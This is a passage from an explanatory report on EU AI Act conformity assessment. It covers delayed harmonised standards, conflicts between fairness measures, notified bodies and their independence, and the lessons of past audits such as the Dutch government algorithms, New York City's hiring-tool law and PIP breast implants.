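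The delay came partly from disagreement. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates about working methods, participation and governance among the hundreds of experts involved. The task was also unusual. Committees normally base standards on methods that engineers already use, but Smith notes that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art.

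The European Commission reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. It also ruled out the short cut of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission concluded that this standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of the management system.

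The missed deadlines could have led to common specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It was also drafting guidelines in case the standards were not ready by 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines can help a provider interpret the law, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

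The delay was one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286, that month. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, about three months later. The other standards were still in development in October. If the Commission took as long to review them, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish them by early September 2027 for the Official Journal to cite them before the duties begin for listed uses.

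The citation was necessary for a presumption of conformity, but it is unclear how much that presumption covers. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption in Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system, whereas EN 18286 concerns quality management, which is in Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can create a presumption for Article 17 too, because it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose, but a provider reading Article 40 literally could not be sure. In any case, the provider of a face identification system cannot avoid an outside audit by using EN 18286 alone, because avoiding one requires standards for the system itself.

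### What the standards contain

EN 18286 applies to companies that provide AI systems, in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation, control over a system's life cycle, and consistency in how companies develop and maintain AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that it addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped draft the standard.

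An auditor could use such a standard to check whether the face identification company has a sound procedure for testing its software and approving the results. The procedure would not settle whether a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable.

The draft standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also leaves that decision to the provider. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and compares the result with its own criteria. It then reduces the risks and evaluates those that remain, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

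One hazard of the applicant-ranking program is that it marks down career breaks, so qualified women lose interviews. The provider can use tests to estimate how often this happens, but it is much harder to say how severe a lost interview is, or how many would be acceptable. An annex to the draft discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", which in a standard means it contains guidance and no requirements.

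This approach may cause difficulty when the Commission reviews the finished standard. Its checklist requires tests to be reproducible and standards to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but a provider that sets its own limit on risk has considerable room for such choices. The Commission could still accept the standard if it thinks the process for setting the limit is strict enough. The draft may also change, since DIN, the German standards body, was collecting comments on it until 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

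Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists the other drafts, including standards on the quality and governance of data sets, on measuring and managing bias, and on cybersecurity. For accuracy, it lists evaluation methods for computer vision, which analyses images. For robustness, an international committee has already published ISO/IEC 24029, a series on neural networks. An auditor can use it, but following it creates no presumption of conformity because the Official Journal has not cited it for the AI Act.

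Standard test methods would be useful even without pass marks. If every provider tested face identification the same way, an auditor could compare one system's false alarm rate with its competitors' rates. The auditor would still need a basis for deciding whether even the lowest rate was acceptable.

### Why a limit is easier to set for electricity

Numerical limits work well for electrical safety. A widely used standard for household appliances limits the leakage current of a portable earthed appliance to 0.75 milliamperes. Engineers can measure this current, and less leakage is always safer. Electric current also affects most people's bodies in similar ways, so a committee can base the limit on physiology.

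Whether a system discriminates depends much more on context. Under EU law, a rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A strength test that rejects more women than men might be justified for firefighters but not for office clerks. The difference in pass rates could be the same for both jobs, so a single limit on that difference would give the wrong result for one of them.

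In 1978 US agencies adopted a numerical rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. They generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it was below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If an employer invited 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women to interview, the ratio would be 70 per cent, which would count as evidence. The employer could still try to justify the difference, and a ratio above 80 per cent did not guarantee that the selection was lawful. A European standard could use a similar figure to decide which systems need closer examination, but not which ones are lawful.

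### When two kinds of equality conflict

People who agree that a system should treat two groups equally may still disagree about what should be equal. The dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, was about this question. The draft Act listed police systems that assess a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk. The adopted Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits and treats other such systems as high-risk.

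Suppose a program flags people who it predicts will reoffend. Four quantities describe its results for a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who actually reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

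Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how they are related:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that a flag is equally reliable in two groups, with a PPV of 0.8, and that the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both, with an FNR of 0.3. If half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, the formula gives:

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7 = 0.175, or 17.5 per cent.
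- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7 = 0.044, or about 4.4 per cent.

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are therefore four times as likely to be falsely flagged as those in group B. The table shows the same result for 2,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 700 | 280 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
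| Non-reoffenders flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The developer could instead make the false-positive rate 17.5 per cent in both groups and keep the false-negative rates equal. The program would then wrongly flag 280 people in group B, as many as it flagged correctly. A flag would be right 80 per cent of the time in group A but only 50 per cent in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on group B.

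A third option keeps flags equally reliable and lowers group A's false-positive rate to 4.4 per cent. By the formula, the program would then have to miss 82.5 per cent of reoffenders in group A, compared with 30 per cent in group B. Unless the program predicts perfectly, it cannot equalise all three measures while the base rates differ.

The conflict is smaller when the groups' base rates are closer. With base rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the false-positive rates would be 17.5 and 14.3 per cent, and a standard might allow that gap. The base rates may also be wrong. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and so will any calculation based on them.

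Better measurement can correct the figures, but someone must still choose which ones should be equal across groups. People who will not reoffend have the most reason to care about false positives, while someone who has to act on a flag needs to know how reliable it is. The Act does not rank these interests, and the draft risk standard would let the company selling the program set the criteria.

### The dispute over private standard-setting

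Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that standardisation bodies would write the rules that matter, and objected that the European Parliament had no binding veto over those standards. The European Commission has since pointed out that Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard that does not fully meet the legal requirements. But the Commission rules on the objection after it has approved the standard, so this power is much weaker than a veto.

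Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on the AI standards committee, along with minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that, by the group's count, 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society.

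The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts use different categories, and outsiders cannot easily check either. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

The Commission also argued that drafting technical specifications requires industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It named several counterweights. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund such groups' work on standards of all kinds, including an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during its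 public enquiry. But the Commission acknowledged that these groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

Some people in industry also want broader participation, though for different reasons. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that European companies could fall behind without balanced standards and inclusive processes. One of its authors heads a company that tests AI systems, which stands to gain from workable standards.

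In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission maintains that the ruling applies only after the Official Journal has cited a standard. It refuses to disclose preparatory documents on the ground that this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. People can therefore demand to read a finished standard but may not be able to find out who argued for it.

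The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open.

This answers part of the objection, since the Commission can reject a standard that contradicts the Act. But the Act does not specify which of the two kinds of equality it requires, so officials cannot use it to check a committee's choice between them. The Commission also says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and a choice of fairness measure can easily look technical. Common specifications would at least make a public authority responsible for the choice, though officials would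 still need technical advice, much of it probably from the same companies.

### Auditing without a standard

An auditor can still do useful work without a harmonised standard, because the provider must document and justify its own solutions. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) reviews existing testing, inspection and certification methods that an auditor could use, and lists the difficulty of putting definitions into practice as one of the remaining gaps. Verma and colleagues note that data quality has no standard measures either, so the auditor may have to judge the measure as well as the result.

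The auditor can first check that the provider set its thresholds before testing. A company that sees a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and only then declares that rate acceptable has not really tested anything. The auditor can then ask how each threshold would affect people. If ten banned people enter the shopping centre each day, the higher of the two thresholds considered earlier would wrongly flag 18 fewer innocent visitors a day but miss one more banned person on average.

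No calculation can determine how many wrongly accused visitors are acceptable for each shoplifter caught, but the auditor can require the company to defend its choice and to show what happens to people after a false alarm. A guard who discreetly checks a photograph does less harm than one who stops the visitor in front of other customers. The auditor can also compare the system with competing products and with guards working without it, since Article 8 of the adopted Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

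To assess fairness, the auditor can ask the provider to report several measures for each group, with confidence intervals, and to explain why it preferred one of them. This would reveal a provider that had reported only the most flattering measure. The notified body can refuse the certificate if the explanation is poor, but if two measures conflict and the provider has a reasonable argument for its choice, the notified body has little legal basis for imposing the other. Another notified body might judge the same argument differently, so until standards or court decisions settle the question, similar systems could pass one audit and fail another.

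## Who would carry out the audits, and can they be relied on?

Without agreed pass marks, a lot depends on the judgement of the notified bodies, most of which would be private companies that already certify products such as lifts or medical devices. A national authority checks their competence and independence before they start. But few seem ready to audit AI, and the provider usually chooses and pays the company that assesses its system.

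### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Suppose a company that certifies medical devices also wants to audit face identification systems. Under Article 31 (29), it applies to the notifying authority of its member state, a public body that may not sell audits or advice. The application lists the assessment procedures and kinds of AI the company claims competence in. It also includes an accreditation certificate, if the company has one.

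Accreditation is a separate check against international standards by a national authority such as the German Accreditation Body. Jacobs and colleagues report that, for audits under Annex VII, the European association of these authorities prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The association chose it because these audits cover a system's technical documentation as well as a company's procedures. The preference is not binding, and for some regulated products the association prefers a standard for auditors of management systems, with extra requirements on product knowledge.

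An applicant without accreditation can submit other evidence. If the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body". *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only organisations that have completed this step may carry out outside audits. The draft gave the Commission and other governments one month to object. The adopted Act allows two weeks for accredited applicants and two months for others.

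A notified body's certificates are valid throughout the EU, so a provider in Portugal can use an auditor in Poland. One national authority that is lenient with its auditors could therefore weaken protection in every member state.

Article 33 (31) requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body must have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. It must also have permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant AI technology, data and legal requirements for every type of system it assesses.

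The adopted Act added that neither the notified body nor its top managers and assessors may help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Without these rules, a firm could advise the face identification company on how to pass the audit and then assess the system it had advised on.

### What a designation covers

A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI covered by its designation. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council created a list of codes for specifying this scope. Eleven codes cover regulated products, three cover biometric uses and eight cover AI technologies. The table shows how they would apply to three systems.

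| System | Product or use | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification in a shopping centre | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, image and video |
| Software that looks for tumours on scans | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, image and video |
| Program that detects emotions in voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signals and audio |

Systems built on human-written rules fall under a separate code, so experience with them does not qualify a company to audit neural networks. The codes are still broad. A body with the two codes for tumour software could also assess software that reads photographs of skin or the retina, although each type of software needs different medical knowledge.

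Recruitment has no code because it needs no outside audit, but the Commission could add one without a new law if that changed.

### How many auditors there are

The Commission lists notified bodies in NANDO, a public database. A provider should check there that a body is listed for the AI Act and for the right codes, because a company may advertise AI audits without being entitled to issue certificates under the Act.

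Member states had probably designated few bodies, if any, to carry out audits by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found in June that the responsible national authorities were clear in only nine of the 27 member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had not appointed a notifying authority, so a company there had nowhere to apply for designation.

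Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of auditors could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB later complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused". Its members want to do this work and would benefit from faster approval, but the European Commission also listed delays in designating assessment bodies among its reasons for proposing the 2026 amendment.

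Experience with medical devices suggests that the shortage could last. Certifiers could apply for designation under the EU's new device law from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019, about 14 months later. An AI auditor that applied in December 2026 and waited as long would be designated in February 2028, two months after the duties for biometric systems begin. The AI procedure may be faster, because it does not require the same joint inspections by experts from several countries. If no auditor is ready in time and the standards are still incomplete, a company with a new face identification system will have to delay its launch.

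### The stopgap for product auditors

Bodies that already assess regulated products can start sooner. Article 43(3) of the draft let them assess the AI in those products without a separate designation if their existing approval had covered independence and competence in AI. The adopted Act kept this arrangement, and the 2026 amendment requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

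The competence condition may be hard to meet. A body approved years ago for toys or pressure equipment may never have had to show that its staff understood machine learning. The amendment requires evidence from the existing approval, so hiring a specialist now might not be enough until an authority has checked the body's competence.

The stopgap may also end before most providers need it. According to Recital 18 of the amendment, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until January 2028, but the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Article 43(3) itself sets only a deadline for applying and gives no end date for the power to assess. A body that applied in time could argue that it may continue while it waits for a decision, and the operative article carries more legal weight than the recital. But a manufacturer might hesitate to rely on a certificate whose validity depended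 on that argument.

The amendment should reduce the paperwork. A body that seeks approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body already designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

### Finding people who can do the work

An auditor of tumour software needs to understand neural networks, medical imaging and the law on certification. Few people know all three, so a notified body will usually need a team. It also has to compete with AI companies for machine learning specialists, and those companies can often pay more.

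Article 34 (33) lets a notified body subcontract some of the work if the provider agrees. It could therefore hire a university laboratory to test a system's resistance to attack. But the notified body remains responsible for the result and must have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work.

Auditors are starting to use AI themselves. *AI for conformity assessments*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in healthcare regulation, describes a November 2026 panel on how notified bodies and makers of healthcare products use it. Speakers at the same conference urged regulatory staff to learn more about AI but warned them against relying on it too much, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

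A language model could quickly check whether a file of several thousand pages contains everything Annex IV requires, or find a test result that contradicts the instructions for use. This could free specialists to examine the system itself. Letting the model judge whether the evidence is convincing is riskier. If the provider used a similar model to write the file, both could miss the same gap, and a well-written file could pass without anyone examining the tests closely.

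### What an audit costs

The Commission's 2021 estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 for verification looks low for a thorough outside audit. At an assumed rate of €250 an hour, €7,500 would pay for 30 hours of work. That might be enough to read a short file, but not to also recruit volunteers and test a face identification system on them.

The larger expense may be the quality management system. A 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it, or roughly €550,000 to €690,000 over five years. A start-up with one AI system cannot spread this cost over several products, as a company with ten could. Providers need a quality management system under internal control too, so dropping the outside audit would not save this money.

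These figures soon caused a dispute. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and could cost a small business with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied that many companies already had a quality management system and would only need to adapt it. That is a fair objection to treating €400,000 as typical, but a new company could still face a bill that large.

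The European Commission estimated in 2025 that its proposed amendment would save between €297 million and €433 million. The estimate covers the whole package, including simpler documentation and registration, so it gives little idea of what an individual audit costs.

### The provider chooses and pays

The provider chooses and pays the notified body that audits its system, and may need it again for the next one, so a strict notified body may lose clients to a more lenient one. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The independence rules prevent a notified body from owning shares in its client, but it still has an interest in keeping the client.

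There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

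The Gujarat experiment suggests that rules on independence work better if someone other than the client selects the auditor and someone else checks the auditor's work. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much difference the choice of auditor made by itself. European certifiers also face closer supervision than the auditors in Gujarat did.

The Act includes some checks of this kind. The notifying authority monitors the bodies it has designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. A certifier therefore risks its whole business if an authority discovers that it has approved unsafe systems. This is a strong deterrent only if authorities look closely enough to find such approvals, and several countries have barely set up their authorities.

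### When the Commission chooses the auditor

Under the 2026 amendment, the provider does not choose the auditor in the few cases where the AI Office is in charge of the outside audit. For example, a company that builds an emotion recognition system on its own general-purpose model applies to the Commission, and the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. If the body does the audit badly, the Commission can immediately remove it from the job. Neither the draft nor the Act adopted in 2024 gave the Commission this role.

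The provider still pays the notified body directly, but that body now has to satisfy the Commission to get more work, which removes part of the conflict of interest. The arrangement also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, but not AI in regulated products. An independent company that trains its own face identification system for shopping centres would normally still choose its own auditor.

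The AI Office will need enough experts to notice poor work. The European Commission estimated that the office's new tasks, most of which concern supervision after sale, would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Their main task is different, so they may not be free to oversee notified bodies.

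### The PIP breast implants

A notified body can approve a manufacturer and miss a serious fraud, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. The notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's founder later told French police that staff had hidden the evidence before the auditors arrived.

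French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received them. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its own task was to check the production process, not the silicone.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have noticed the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required. In February 2017, the Court ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

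The Court of Justice also held that notified bodies assess devices to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, whereas a Paris appeal court found in 2021, in a case brought by other women, that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

An AI provider that sold a different model from the approved one would be easier to catch than PIP was, because an auditor could compare the digital fingerprints of the two models. But Annex VII does not require this comparison, and an auditor who is convinced by the provider's documents may see no reason to make it, even though PIP's documents also described the right silicone.

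### The reforms that followed

In 2013 the European Commission recommended surprise visits to makers of medical devices, and in 2017 a new law made them compulsory. National authorities now work with experts from other European countries when they assess organisations applying to carry out audits, as the Commission's *Notified bodies* explains. The AI Act has few equivalents of these measures for stand-alone systems.

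| Safeguard | Higher-risk medical devices | Stand-alone AI systems under Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the company | At least once a year | "Periodic", with no set frequency |
| Surprise visits | At least once every five years | Not required |
| Tests after approval | Required for a sample of devices during surprise visits | Optional |
| Same lead auditor | Normally no more than three years in a row | No limit |
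| Approval of the notified body | National authority, with experts from other countries | National authority, though other states can object |

The stronger rules would cover the tumour software because device law also applies to it. For the face identification system, a notified body could choose to make surprise visits and test the version that customers use, but it would compete for clients with other bodies that did neither.

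## What have audits of learned systems found in practice?

Providers of stand-alone systems do not have to meet the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027, so the closest evidence comes from audits done for other reasons. These audits mostly found missing records and weak controls. Journalists, researchers and regulators uncovered most of the well-known cases in which a system treated a group of people wrongly.

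### Two pilot audits

Benbouzid and colleagues developed their audit procedure within the research consortium etami and tried it on two systems from etami members. The auditors and the organisations they audited were therefore partners, which probably gave the auditors easier access than a notified body would have.

The procedure adapts a common method for auditing a company's computer systems. The auditor maps the system onto four stages: defining its purpose, managing data, building the model and putting it into use. For the stages that matter most, the auditor picks questions from a European Commission checklist, such as whether users understand the system's decisions, then collects evidence from the developer's documents and from experiments on the system. The final report recommends improvements and sets out when to audit again.

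One pilot audit examined a program that helps engineers set up a complex safety component, typically an electric motor that moves a heavy object. The component has to work at different temperatures and on slopes. The program learned from the engineers' past knowledge and shows them a ranked list of settings to choose from. The auditors worked with the product's owner, its lead developer and the designer of its interface.

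The program was almost ready for sale, but the auditors could not see the actual data or all the models from its development, because some were no longer accessible. They recorded the evaluation measures, the data specification and the training method as "not known".

The auditors still found that the screen did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were. The program also did not log which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether they were thinking about the list or just taking the top entry. The auditors suggested logging the choices and sometimes shuffling the list. If engineers kept picking the first entry when better ones were lower down, that would show they were relying on the program too much. The auditors also asked the developer to document what performance would be acceptable in different conditions.

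The other pilot examined the camera software of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. During rehabilitation exercises, the software analyses the patient's face for signs of pain, and the robot stops if the software detects any. The project was at an early stage and had too few records of its data and models to audit. The auditors sent a questionnaire and identified what the developers needed to document, including how the software complies with data protection law when it records faces and bodies. They did not measure how often the software missed signs of pain.

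Benbouzid and colleagues found that a late audit makes compliance much more expensive, because developers struggle to trace the causes of failures in work they never documented. They recommend checking whether a system is auditable before planning the audit. They give no figures for the hours or money the pilots took.

Many of these gaps would matter under the Act, because a notified body could refuse a certificate over missing records of data and training or weak safeguards against overreliance. But neither pilot estimated an error rate, so the pilots give little idea of whether an audit would catch a well-documented system that works badly.

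### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch government's independent auditor, published a much larger review, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. Only three of the nine algorithms met all its basic requirements. The court chose algorithms it thought risky, so the result can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

The requirements covered governance, models and data, privacy, and IT management. The Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), describes how the auditors applied them. Each organisation explained how it limited each risk and supplied documents as evidence. At least two auditors rated each precaution as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then judged how much risk remained. An algorithm failed if the risk was still high on even one important point.

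The auditors could inspect most of the models and broadly explain how they worked. They based their ratings on documents, interviews and what they saw during the interviews, so they did not measure error rates themselves.

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. One uses a decision tree to help decide whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to the owners of number plates, and the third alerts local councils to benefit payments they should check. Only two of the nine were technically complex, and both failed. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show what the problems of learned systems look like to an auditor.

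The first was image recognition software that checks the quality of passport photographs. The responsible agency had outsourced the software's development and maintenance without clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features the software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected photographs of some nationalities more often. In a letter published by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), the agency replied that it had already improved its control over the supplier and that nobody had complained about the software. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since someone whose photograph is rejected may just have another taken.

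The other was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the police used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. It learned from past data, so it could have created a feedback loop by sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already watched closely. The police did not check for this kind of bias. They had also collected data on nationality that the system did not use, and had not assessed its effects on privacy.

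Some of the failures were unrelated to learning. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only the right staff could access or change the algorithm and its data, and this was the main reason three of them failed. An auditor of conventional software would look for the same fault.

### What the Dutch auditors found later

The Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying, because neither seemed to accept the need to act on its findings. NL Times has since reported that the police discontinued CAS. The Court still audits three algorithms each year, according to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry (2025). A concern it raised in 2022 about an algorithm that assesses risk in youth justice lapsed in 2023, according to its report on that year.

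Its latest police audit examined iTrechter, a system that uses profiles and raises questions about data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The auditors answered questions about it from the lower house of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police could justify the characteristics in the profiles the auditors examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral characteristic disadvantages one group. For about half the profiles, they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.

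The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for iTrechter either, so they had similar gaps in another system four years after the CAS audit. They also could not always demonstrate that iTrechter was secure, because some of its software was outdated. They plan to replace it.

The Court has advantages that a notified body would lack: it chooses which systems to audit, is not paid by the organisations it audits, and publishes its findings. Even so, some of those organisations disputed its conclusions, and it could only recommend changes. A notified body can withhold a certificate, but it would not normally audit a police system outside biometrics.

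### New York City's hiring tools

New York City requires the closest existing equivalent to an outside audit of the applicant-ranking program. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

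The audit only compares selection rates. For each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can legally publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that selected applicants at random would get nearly perfect ratios.

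Auditors may combine data from several employers, which can hide problems. Suppose one employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while another employer's version selects 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. In each case, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5. Together they select 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, although a system's faults are easiest to miss in small groups.

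Few employers published anything. In September 2023, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported that a search had found results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18, just under 5 per cent, and notices to applicants for 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read each CV can argue that none of these applies, and does not have to report that decision to anyone. Wright and colleagues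 call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below that suggests possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits are probably not a representative sample, because employers with bad results had a reason to stop using their tools, decide that the law did not apply, or withhold the results.

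### How well the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

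The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies, among which the responsible New York City agency found one case of non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases were not proven, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints could not make up for the missing disclosures because applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

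The Act also lets the company make the first judgement of whether its system is high-risk. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that government organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. It counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent of all the systems were in the government's public register of algorithms.

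Unlike New York's law, the adopted Act requires providers that claim the exemption for low-risk systems to register them, which gives authorities a list of claims to check. But a provider that decides its product is not on the Annex III list does not have to register it. Authorities would have to find such products themselves, as New York's authorities had to.

### Medical AI with a CE mark

Hospitals already read scans with learned systems that have a CE mark under medical device law. The record of these products gives some idea of what the public can learn from a certificate.

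In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 AI products for radiology and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence on anything beyond technical performance or diagnostic accuracy, such as whether the software changed doctors' decisions or helped patients.

In a 2025 follow-up, Antonissen, van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 173 products and the studies of them published up to March 2023. The share of products with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36 to 66 per cent, and the share with evidence on more than accuracy had risen from 18 to 31 per cent. But only 45 per cent of the studies were independent of the companies selling the products, a slightly smaller share than before.

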